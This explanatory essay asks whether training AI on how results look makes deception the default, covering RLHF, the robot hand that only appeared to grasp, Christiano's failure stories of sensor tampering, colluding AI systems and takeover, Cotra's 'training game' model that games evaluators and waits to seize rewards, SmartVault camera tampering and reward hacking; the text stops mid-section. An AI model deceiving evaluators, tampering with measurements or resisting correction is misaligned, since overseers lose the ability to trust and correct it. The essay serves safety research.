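# Does Training AI on How Results Look Make Deception the Default?

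## What does it mean to train an AI system on how its results look?

Reinforcement learning builds AI systems by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. The reward often comes from a judgment of the result, based only on what the judge can see. A person who rates an AI-written summary may never have read the original document. A program that scores computer code runs only the tests its developers thought of. A poor result that looks as good as a good one receives the same reward, and one that looks better receives a higher reward, so training favors it. Some AI safety researchers conclude that strong enough training of this kind will by default produce systems that mislead whoever judges them. Others think that training on imperfect judgments can still produce honest systems,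 or that judging can improve enough to keep pace with the systems.

A system's policy is the learned rule that determines what it does with a given input. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first its policy is close to random, and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, training shifts the policy toward heating a cold room and switching the heater off in a warm one, because those choices earn more reward.

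Lambert's thermostat earns its reward for the temperature itself. A real one would earn it for the reading on a thermometer, which can differ from the temperature elsewhere in the room. If the thermometer hangs beside the heater, a policy that keeps that corner at 70°F while the far end of the room freezes would score perfectly. The temperature throughout the room is part of the state of the world. The reading is the observation, the part of the situation that reaches the evaluator. The evaluator is the person, program or AI model whose judgment sets the reward.

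Two different states, s and s′, can produce the same observation, O(s) = O(s′), where O(s) is what the evaluator observes of state s. Any reward that depends only on the observation must then be the same for both, so the difference between them falls in a blind spot. Blind spots also arise when the evaluator sees everything but fails to understand it, as when a reviewer can see a whole program but misses the flaw in it.

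### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the reward as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A person can recognize success at such tasks, but scoring every action would take far too much of their time, since the AI systems being trained need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict the person's judgments and used its predictions as the reward. The general method is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

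The policy starts out acting at random, moving a simulated robot or playing a video game. The software shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behavior, and the person picks the better clip, declares a tie or declines to compare them. The contractors who did this work were told to judge only what they saw in the clip. The software then fits the second network, the reward model, to the recorded choices, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy toward behavior that the reward model scores highly. The changed policy supplies new clips, and the process repeats.

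OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 such judgments. A person spent less than an hour giving them, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, so the reward model scored nearly everything the policy did in the person's place.

The way the reward model learns explains what happens at a blind spot. It gives each clip a total score, R, and predicts that a person comparing clips A and B will prefer A with probability

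exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit people's choices. Equal scores predict an even split. If A scores one point higher than B, the prediction is that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 percent. Suppose A shows a real success and B shows a fake that looks identical. The evaluators have no reason to prefer either, so their choices split evenly and the best-fitting scores are equal. If the fake looks slightly better, it gets the higher score. The reward model may receive data that the evaluators never saw, such as the exact positions of simulated objects, but it learns which data matter only from the evaluators' choices.

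Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to adjust the language model to score highly on the reward model. The contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

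RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model. Lambert also describes a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. Because a wrong answer can sometimes pass the program's check, the argument about deception applies to automated evaluators as well as human ones.

Developers know the reward model is an imperfect stand-in, and in RLHF they usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. The penalty limits how far training moves the policy, but it applies whether the work is getting better or only looks better.

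### The robot hand

The best-known example of such drift comes from the same 2017 project, though OpenAI described it in the announcement and not in the research paper. The task was for a simulated robot to grasp an object. Evaluators watched through a single camera, which gave them little sense of depth. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. Evaluators preferred clips of the hand covering the object to clips of the hand off to one side, so the reward model learned to score that position highly and the policy produced it more often. The policy was presumably also more likely to find this position by chance than a real grasp.

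OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The announcement contains no figures on how often the trick occurred or how long it went unnoticed, so the case shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

The robot hand could deceive without anyone intending it to. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the policy receives information about the simulated scene, and training adjusts it using the predicted reward. It needs no description of a person, a camera or a belief. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, still count the hand as a case of deception. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or goals. A later survey with the same short title, *AI Deception*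 (2025), also does not require intention. Drawing on the study of animal signals, it counts a signal as deceptive if it leads its receiver into a false belief and an action that benefits the signaler.

In the argument about training, deception means behavior that systematically gives evaluators false beliefs because doing so earned reward, whether or not the system internally represents what they believe.

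*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit to the trade. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the fact, but nothing selected the concealment for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov concludes that a deceptive-looking output is not enough to establish a deceptive mechanism. The program does not count as deceptive in the sense needed here either, because the behavior must earn reward and no reward favored the false report. The robot hand does count, because the evaluators' mistaken approval made its behavior common.

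Some definitions of deception require more than a history of reward. The one from Ward and colleagues, set out in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), requires intention. The target must also come to accept something false, and the deceiver must not itself act as though it were true. An agent believes a proposition, under this definition, if it acts as though it observes the proposition to be true and would act differently if it observed it to be false. One could test the robot hand this way by putting the object in its grip and seeing whether its movements change, but OpenAI reported no such test. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues more bluntly that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead, and that the worry about scheming AI is a worry about intentions.

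Much of this disagreement is about words. An evaluator who approves a failed grasp has a false belief whatever went on inside the policy, and the wrong behavior gets rewarded. But the policy's inner workings affect what happens next. If it has only learned one position of the hand, it stops fooling people once the camera moves, whereas a policy that keeps track of what the evaluator can see could look for another position. The reward-based sense of deception covers both kinds of policy, without specifying which one a given training run will produce.

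### The argument in five premises

The argument generalizes from the robot hand to any system under strong enough training of this kind.

1. The reward depends on what the evaluator observes, and on the state of the world only through those observations.
2. Some bad results look as good to the evaluator as good results do, or better.
3. A strong enough search over possible behaviors finds ways to produce such results.
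4. Training reinforces the behaviors that earned high reward, including these.
5. Evaluators who try to correct the problem also work from observations, so a result that deceives well enough to earn the reward can escape correction too.

It follows, according to the argument, that strong training on evaluators' judgments will by default produce policies that manipulate how things look.

The first premise does little more than describe the method. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts it in mathematical form. When people see only part of what happened and the training ignores this, the policy that scores best is the one whose results look best to them.

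The second premise depends mostly on its last two words. If a fake looks only as good as the real thing, both earn the same reward, and the easier behavior may win. If the fake looks better, it earns more reward, so training pushes toward it. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who sees an error knows that the installation failed. Without one the user is unsure, and an optimistic user gives a higher rating to the assistant that hid the failure. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on her work at Google DeepMind, imagines a user who asks for a table at a full restaurant. The model breaks into the booking system and replaces another guest's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. In both examples the honest result is a report of failure,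 so the pressure to deceive is likely to be strongest where the system cannot do what the user asked.

Premise 3 is about how powerful the search is. The robot hand shows that the methods of 2017 could find a crude trick in a simple scene. It doesn't show whether stronger training would find elaborate ones, such as faking the camera feeds in SmartVault, an imaginary diamond vault run by an AI system.

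As stated, the fourth premise does not establish which policy the system will learn. Reward reinforces particular actions on particular occasions, and many different policies would have led to the same actions. If most of the rewarded results were honest successes and a few were fakes, they fit a policy of making things look good, but they also roughly fit a policy of doing good work with occasional lapses. Which of the two training produces depends on how the system generalizes.

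On premise 5, the robot hand counts against the argument, because people at OpenAI noticed the trick, identified the blind spot and removed it. To reach the conclusion from this case, one has to assume that there will be tricks the designers also miss. That assumption becomes more plausible as systems take on work that people cannot easily check, but the robot hand doesn't support it.

### What "by default" means

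"By default" means that developers should expect deception if they train a system hard on evaluators' judgments and take no specific measures against misleading results. The white lines in the robot's scene were such a measure, so their success does not refute the claim. The claim also does not imply that all training on evaluators' judgments ends in deception, or that today's systems already usually deceive their evaluators.

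The early record with language models would contradict either of those stronger claims. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on human rankings and sample answers made GPT-3 more truthful in some respects. On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41 percent to 21 percent. A rater can check such answers against the text, so the improvement came where the blind spot was small, roughly as the second premise would predict. Approval has also worked against truthfulness. Lambert recounts that in April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it told a user who felt like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful." He notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

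How much "by default" matters also depends on what developers routinely do. Lang and colleagues show that their result holds for RLHF applied naively. If the training accounts for what the evaluator cannot see, it can sometimes recover what the person really wants, though in other cases the feedback leaves the answer ambiguous. If such measures became routine, the conditional could still be true but apply to hardly any real training.

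Critics have four main replies to the argument. A model may learn to be honest even from imperfect feedback, because honesty fits most of the rewarded examples. Evaluators may improve, especially with help from AI systems that point out flaws they would have missed. The truth about a result often comes out later, and developers can use it to correct mistaken rewards. And more sensors and richer feedback may shrink the evaluators' blind spots until faking a result is harder than achieving it.

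## How do the gradual failure stories get from good reports to disaster?

The robot hand fooled its evaluators until someone noticed the trick and drew lines in the scene. The argument ends in disaster only if such corrections eventually stop working. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, has written two stories about how that could happen. In both, people catch deceptive behavior and successfully fix it until the world becomes too complicated for anyone to check.

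*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with five pairs of tasks, and in each pair only one task can be done by trial and error. For example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But this does not work for someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he hopes for, because no quick measurement shows which attempts succeeded.

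| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether someone is persuaded | Whether they have worked out what is true |
| How uncertain they feel | How much they know |
| How satisfied they say they are | How good their life is |
| Reported crime | Actual crime |
| Wealth on paper | Real control over resources |

Institutions already lean toward the easily measured goals in the left-hand column. Machine learning would push them further, since it can search through an enormous number of strategies for achieving any measurable goal. People would therefore give AI systems proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they care about, which would work well at first. A police force judged by complaints and by how safe residents say they feel can improve both by preventing crime. Christiano expects stronger optimization to lead it to hide its failures, suppress complaints and create a false sense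 of security. Investors who want to do good with their profits would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they had done so.

For a while people would respond by improving the proxies and banning particular abuses. As the economy grew more complex, that work would also become too hard for people to do without help. They would hand it to AI systems, but they would have to train those systems on something measurable too, so the original problem would recur in the systems meant to fix it.

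Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People really would get richer for a while, and they could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions never lead to anything and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold responsible.

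Part II of the essay is about systems that seek influence and perform well in training because doing so helps them get it. Once society depends on enough of these systems, a war or natural disaster could set off a chain of failures that people could not recover from.

### From judging designs to judging results

Christiano's second story, published in April 2021, describes in more detail how the repairs fail. It opens with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories and shipping, choose investments and design drones. At first engineers can judge a factory design by looking at it. Then the designs become too complicated, and people judge them by results: whether the products sell, whether the company pays its shareholders, whether the city survives the war game. Training now optimizes how those results look to people. This works as long as making a good product is the easiest way to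 get good sales figures.

Then the first frauds appear. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when they try to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the city's outgoing communications to make everything seem fine.

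None of this is hard to fix. When a fraud comes to light, developers give the system a large penalty, even if its results looked good at the time. They replace the original audit figures with corrected ones and check on the city by satellite. Training now favors results that look good today and will still look good next year. The systems have seen enough fraud to recognize what investigators eventually uncover, and they avoid doing it. In most cases honest work is the surest way to leave nothing for an investigator to find, so the new target stays close to what people want.

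People keep strengthening the checks. They audit the auditors and put cameras in the auditors' offices. If someone tampers with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. By this stage the systems are optimizing for a whole network of sensors to show no trouble, which is hard to achieve. People still understand the world well enough to be fairly confident that anything seriously wrong would be reported somewhere.

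The network also solves problems that would otherwise be terrifying. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new rules and extensive surveillance allow each attack to be traced to someone who is held liable, and AI systems everywhere learn to avoid such attacks. No human really understands how the rules work. People judge them by the fact that the attacks have stopped, and they judge arms treaties by the fact that no one is dying. Many people are frightened, but no country can stop the process on its own without becoming militarily irrelevant.

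Warnings fail next. Early on, watchdog systems can explain why a particular development is dangerous, and people act on what they learn. But a model trained to look for frightening stories will always find some, and as the world becomes harder to understand, people lose the ability to tell which are true. Some AI auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more skeptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in terms a person would follow. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for.

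In these stories, the final failure doesn't appear in any report. The systems would have forecast and avoided any catastrophe that the cameras would show, so the only ones left are those that also disable the cameras. Machines exploit weaknesses that other machines have built into the sensors, seize data centers, and replace the training data with endless good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Researchers use the term "sensor tampering" for changing what a measuring device reports instead of changing the thing it measures.

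The machines in the story all work properly. Christiano explained to one reader that each machine searches for plans whose outcomes people will judge to be good in hindsight, and finds them. Another reader objected that such stories need an AI too stupid to tell a measurement from the thing measured. Christiano replied that these systems understand the difference clearly. He compared them to humans, who still care about love and friendship even though they know that evolution selected for the number of their descendants.

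The weak point in the defenses is how people improve them. Existing sensors can help people build new ones, but any system that builds them must itself optimize something people can already measure. Real progress requires someone to foresee a kind of failure that no sensor has yet recorded, and in the story humans do this too slowly.

### How much weight the story can bear

Christiano's own forecast was more optimistic than this story. He wrote that in the story alignment is somewhat harder, society copes more competently and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he put it at around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He was more optimistic mainly because he expected people to have more time and to make much more progress. In the comments on the 2019 essay, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Even if they fail, he expected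 them to prevent overt disasters such as compromised sensors for a long time. He told Filan that the failure to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance of success.

The story also assumes that in new situations the models keep trying to produce results that people would judge to be good. Christiano considered this one of its least realistic features. A model might instead learn to care about the reward recorded for its own training run, or acquire some unrelated goal and perform well only until it had power. He thought such systems would usually fail sooner and that extra sensors would do less to stop them, though he saw more technical ways of preventing the problem.

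He also doubted that society would be so competent and united, and thought widespread fraud and theft by AI systems might overwhelm it much earlier. Ihor Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that people who study the risks of superintelligent AI pay too little attention to futures in which humanity responds extremely incompetently. If Kendiukhov is right, a failure less subtle than that of a hundred well-placed cameras might be enough to cause disaster.

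Each added detail makes a story less likely, so a detailed account of disaster is poor evidence that disaster is probable. But such an account can show that premise 5 of the argument, on which a good enough deception also escapes correction, does not require evaluators to be careless. In Christiano's story, evaluators respond sensibly every time and still lose. For that to happen in reality, people would have to run out of ways to check results before they found a training method that did not depend on such checks. The story does not show which would come first.

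### Playing the training game

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), tells a version set mostly inside one company. The company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a huge range of tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance, until it can carry out scientific research on its own. Cotra argues that AI is more likely than not to take over if three assumptions hold:

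- AI companies race to train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity.
- This kind of training keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder, up to the point where models can advance science and technology by themselves.
- Companies work hard to make models behave well from day to day but take only the most basic precautions against a takeover.

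She thinks it is plausible that the training method will scale that far. She makes the assumptions about racing and safety to show what would happen without further precautions, and does not claim they are true.

A model able to do AI research would know a lot about how it is trained and what its evaluators like to see. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would earn more reward by hiding this than by reporting it. She argues that modern evaluators have mistaken convictions too. Training would therefore push Alex toward what she calls "playing the training game," which means making its behavior look as desirable as possible, including how safe it seems, while knowingly disregarding the researchers' intentions whenever that earns more reward. This strategy takes more understanding than the robot hand had, because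 Alex has to know that its evaluators would object.

Cotra expects that punishing the lies Magma catches would eliminate nearly all the bad behavior researchers can detect, but she still thinks Alex would do whatever earns the most reward. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, that means manipulating them, and if Magma tests Alex with staged opportunities to cheat, it means working out which ones are staged. Straightforward honesty can at best match the reward from this strategy, and only if training includes no situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more.

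While Magma keeps Alex in the lab, the damage is limited to flattery, white lies and neglect of whatever evaluators fail to notice. After deployment, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and evaluators fall back on crude signs such as whether profits are rising. Cotra argues that at some point Alex could get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by continuing to please people. If it tried too early and failed, Magma would penalize the attempt, which would favor a model that waits until it can succeed.

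Cotra's claim about penalties is the most disputable step. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) wrote that a penalized system may learn not to misbehave, or it may learn to make sure that nobody ever finds out. Both policies avoid the behavior that people caught, and he said it was very unclear which one training would produce. He put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of percent. Cotra expects the second policy because, she argues, a few undetected lies are enough to earn it more reward. Her argument is persuasive only if such lies occur in training often enough to matter, and if training favors the policy that exploits them over a simpler honest one that earns almost as much.

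### Would nobody notice?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* uses an early example of optimization. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of problems. He later used it to plan his meals, and told his wife to feed him whatever diet the computer produced. The first result included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

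Dantzig's experience shows that people can notice when an optimized result is absurd and ignore it, but his program had not selected diets for how sensible they would look to him. In Christiano's stories, the optimization targets human approval, so it has already discarded the plans that would look as silly as the vinegar. Dantzig's experience is therefore much less reassuring about training on evaluators' judgments than about crude proxies.

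Readers of the 2021 story asked why no inspector AI would expose the coming attack on the sensors, given how large a reward it could earn. Christiano conceded that if the danger could be explained to people, they would train systems to explain it. His story therefore requires plans that do not seem clearly bad to humans even after someone has pointed out every catch. Such plans might depend on interactions between computer systems that nobody can work out, or on effects that would be too expensive to test. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his own expectations.

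In the 2023 talk, Christiano gave another reason why AI systems might not stop one another. If developers train many systems in similar ways, the systems may share the same flaw. Each system does best by behaving well as long as the others would stop it from misbehaving. If a war or some other shock made a joint takeover likely to succeed, joining in could become the better choice for all of them at once. Christiano compared this to the way a coup or revolt can suddenly gain support. This account requires the systems to predict what the others will do, in addition to wanting good-looking reports.

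The commenter Wei Dai asked why researchers in the story do not use AI to improve alignment, for example by having AI advisers criticize one another's proposals. Christiano answered that they do, and that developers in the story trained their systems with these methods or better ones. He assumed for the story that the methods would fail, but thought it more likely that real AI systems would help solve the problem in time. One commenter on the 2019 essay expected the problem in Part I to be solved by default, since people could use AI to strengthen their own reasoning.

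### What would make the damage permanent?

People have recovered from many bad measures by replacing them. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, argued that Part I describes a lasting catastrophe only if something stops people from replacing the bad measures this time, and he proposed five mechanisms. Whoever gives up a profitable system first loses out to competitors. Those who benefit from the systems lobby against regulation. The evidence of harm stays ambiguous because every official measure is improving. Society comes to depend on AI and loses the skills to do without it. Finally, the AI systems resist correction. In Clarke's account, the first three mechanisms explain why people would delay, and the last two explain why the delay could become permanent.

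His closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori tribe had good reason to trade with the British, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars of the period. At first, trade left the Māori better off. But the British bought land at unreasonably low prices, including more than 30 percent of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war. The parallel shows how a people can lose control of its future through a series of bargains that each make sense. It also includes an opponent with its own aims, which critics say is missing from the gradual failure story.

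Clarke also worried that AI systems interfering with measurements would be harder to catch than human officials doing the same. Rohin Shah objected in the comments that machine learning systems are much easier to inspect than people, so replacing employees with them one at a time would not necessarily make an institution more opaque. Clarke accepted this, but suggested that competition might push companies toward arrangements unlike any human institution and harder to understand.

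One critic examined the five mechanisms and concluded that none would lead to existential catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI sought power. Society can depend heavily on a technology and still repair it, as YouTube did when it changed its recommendation system from maximizing clicks to learning from human feedback. Christiano agreed that the catastrophic versions of his story are a form of power-seeking, and that power-seeking is the main thing that would make the problem permanent. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow"*, a comment on a later discussion, adds that many readers had wrongly taken Part I to be about systems without goals of their own.

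Training on how results look can explain the deception, but permanent loss of control also requires systems that act to prevent correction. In the 2021 story, the aim of getting good reports leads systems to do both. An investigator might turn a good report into a bad one, so a system that plans ahead to get good reports has a reason to stop the investigation. A policy that had learned only a particular trick, as the robot hand may have, would have no such reason.

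### Reading the warning signs

Cotra expected the evidence to remain ambiguous for a long time. If ordinary safety work succeeds, researchers will find bad behavior in weaker models, train it out and see less of it in stronger ones. They would see the same pattern if stronger models had learned to recognize what the tests reward. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes a similar trend, in which more capable models are also more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. On Cotra's reasoning, researchers cannot tell from such a trend alone whether a model is honest or just good at passing the tests.

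Christiano was more hopeful about experiments, saying in 2023 that if these problems are real, researchers will probably get clear evidence of them in advance, including fairly compelling lab demonstrations. He was less confident about how developers would respond. When a system does something alarming, he said, they will be tempted to add the incident to the training data as an example of what not to do, and the system may learn that if it is going to misbehave, it has to do so on a larger scale.

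## Why would a search for good-looking results find faked ones?

Alex, the model in Cotra's story, deceives its evaluators because it understands them well enough to see when deception will benefit it. A much simpler system could also deceive people by considering a great many plans and carrying out the one whose result looks best.

The standard example is the SmartVault, the imaginary diamond vault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the vault's complicated machinery, so an AI system runs it:

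1. A predictor, a model that forecasts camera images, receives the recent footage and a possible sequence of actions. It outputs what the camera would show if the vault took those actions.
2. People look at predicted footage and judge how good the outcome looks. A second model learns to imitate their judgments, so that nobody has to watch every prediction.
3. A search goes through many action sequences and scores the predicted footage for each. For simplicity, one can picture it trying every sequence in turn.
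4. The vault carries out the sequence with the best score.

A person could follow a simple plan, such as shutting a door in front of a thief, but many of the plans are far too complicated to follow. For those, the evaluator can judge only the predicted footage at the end, which shows a diamond on its pedestal. The plan may have kept the thief out, but it may instead have swapped the diamond for a fake or altered the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there.

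No part of this system has to aim to deceive anyone. The predictor forecasts the footage correctly, the second model imitates the evaluators correctly, and the search picks the highest score. But to forecast what an altered camera will show, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues want to train a model to report this information. The training might produce an honest reporter, which gives its own best estimate of the truth, or an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. They also favor adding cameras but don't want to rely on them.

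### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which an agent has complete control over what it observes. The agent's observations pass through a "delusion box." Along with each ordinary action, the agent sends the box a program that can rewrite the next observation before it arrives.

Ring and Orseau compared four idealized agents, each of which always takes the action with the highest expected value. An agent that maximizes reward can program the box to report the top reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent can earn no more than 1 if the box doesn't exist. So the agent will use the box once p exceeds 1/(2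 − r), if not sooner. That threshold is 67 percent if r is 0.5 and 91 percent if r is 0.9, so an agent that expects more reward without using the box has to be surer that the box exists.

An agent that pursues a single goal compares how long it would take to reach the goal and to fake it, because the goal loses half its value with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes 10 steps and faking the observations takes 3, the agent will use a box that fakes them once it sees more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists. An agent that tries to predict its observations uses the box to make them predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

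*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. It proposes that an agent should value outcomes according to its model of the environment instead of its raw observations. The thought experiment also makes faking easy by assuming that a short program can produce any observation. Altering the SmartVault's camera, however, might take a long and delicate plan.

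### Choosing the best-looking of many plans

Suppose the SmartVault draws N plans at random and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best. Suppose also that one percent of all plans protect the diamond, 0.01 percent tamper with the camera, and the rest visibly fail. Plans that protect the diamond are then a hundred times as common as plans that tamper with the camera.

If tampering looks slightly better than success, perhaps because the faked picture is a little sharper, a single tampering plan beats every honest one. The chance that at least one of the N plans tampers is

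1 − (1 − 0.0001)^N.

If honest and tampering plans look equally good, the search chooses at random among the good-looking plans, about 1 percent of which tamper. Considering more plans makes it more likely that at least one looks good, but doesn't change this share. If tampering looks slightly worse, the search chooses it only when it finds no good-looking honest plan.

| Plans considered | Chance of tampering if it looks slightly better | If it looks identical | If it looks slightly worse |
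|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 1% | almost 0% |

(With 100 plans and identical looks, the chance is below 1 percent because about a third of the time no plan looks good at all.)

Now suppose honest and tampering plans look identical on camera, but thieves become more skilled, so that only 0.001 percent of plans protect the diamond. There are then ten tampering plans for every honest one, and a search that breaks ties at random picks a tampering plan about 91 percent of the time. The search picks tampering more often because protecting the diamond has become harder, even though the camera is no easier to fool.

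*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives general formulas for AI systems that generate many answers and submit one that an imperfect checker accepts. If the system chooses at random among the accepted answers, its success rate rises with more attempts up to a ceiling, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If it submits the answer with the highest score, its success rate approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. Small searches succeed about as often as they would with a perfect checker, and only large ones do noticeably worse.

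In practice, the top-scoring answers can be better or worse than other good-looking ones. Iyengar used existing data from Llama 3.1 70B, an older language model. On a set of mathematics problems, submitting the highest-scoring of 4 to 64 answers gave a correct result 86 to 93 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for choosing among answers that AI judges accepted. On a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct about 43 percent of the time, worse than relying on a single AI judge.

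### From searching to training

RLHF does not pick one plan out of N, but it is sensitive to the same two things: how common each behavior is to begin with and how good it looks. Under the standard form of the penalty for drifting from the starting point, the best-scoring policy multiplies each behavior's starting probability by exp(reward/β), where a larger β means a stronger penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the SmartVault's numbers, the odds of tampering against honest success become

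(0.0001 / 0.01) × exp(d/β),

where d is the extra reward that tampering earns. If d is zero, the odds stay at 1 to 100. They become even when d is about 4.6 times β. When d is ten times β, the policy tampers about 220 times for every honest success. Weakening the penalty therefore works much like considering more plans, because it magnifies any difference in looks but leaves ties alone.

A real training run may never reach this best-scoring policy. Training can reinforce only what the policy tries, and a policy that settles on an honest method early may never try tampering.

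The frequencies in the example are also much too high for random actions. Christiano and colleagues say the same about their own example, in which the vault has a 1 percent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 percent chance of tampering. But a practical search isn't random. In their example, some plans share an innocent-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, that raises the chance of tampering to 49 percent. Among all plans, 2 percent make the diamond look safe, and half of those tamper. Among plans with this feature, 50 percent make it look safe, and about 98 percent of those tamper. A search that learns which features predict good-looking footage would quickly favor this one.

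### When is faking easier than doing?

The argument about deception therefore holds only if faked results look better than real ones or are easier to find. Christiano states a similar condition in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He warns that people may accidentally build powerful systems that find creative ways to corrupt their measurements "if tampering with sensors is easier than actually achieving our goals."

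Dragan's example of the full restaurant is an extreme case of this condition. No honest plan can get a reservation, so any plan that appears to get one either fakes it or steals someone else's. More generally, a task meets the condition when success is rare or slow and the evaluator sees only a report of it. Someone who asks for an investment that will do well over thirty years can, for now, judge only the forecast, and a convincing forecast is much easier to produce than a good investment.

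Christiano's post gives an example from mathematics, the Fermat test, which is a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. One picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and almost all numbers that pass are prime. But some numbers that are not prime, known as Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

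If a number is picked at random, passing the test is good evidence that it is prime. Passing is much weaker evidence if someone searched for a number that passes and also has some other property, because that property may be rare among primes and common among other numbers. In an extreme case, someone might search for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a. No prime meets those conditions, so any number the search finds will be a composite that passes the test. If the search counts upward, the first one it finds is 561.

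Other tasks are easy to do and hard to fake. Sorting a list takes very little computation, and a simple program can check that the result is in order and nothing is missing. A policy gains little by attacking the checker when it could just sort the list.

A hard task leads to deception only when a fake result can pass the check, and some checks are very hard to fool. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of proof checkers, which verify every step of a formal mathematical proof. If the checker accepts a proof, the proof is correct. However hard the theorem is, a search for a proof that passes will find a real one or none at all, as long as the system can't tamper with the checker.

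### Testing the comparison on AI agents

Experiments on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, suggest that the relative ease of cheating matters. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models jobs such as searching logs and building data pipelines. Each job left room for shortcuts, such as copying the answer from a file intended for the grading program. Thaman also made harder versions, with more data and tighter limits on time and memory, but left the same shortcuts in place. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 steps in the harder versions, compared with 12 in the originals.

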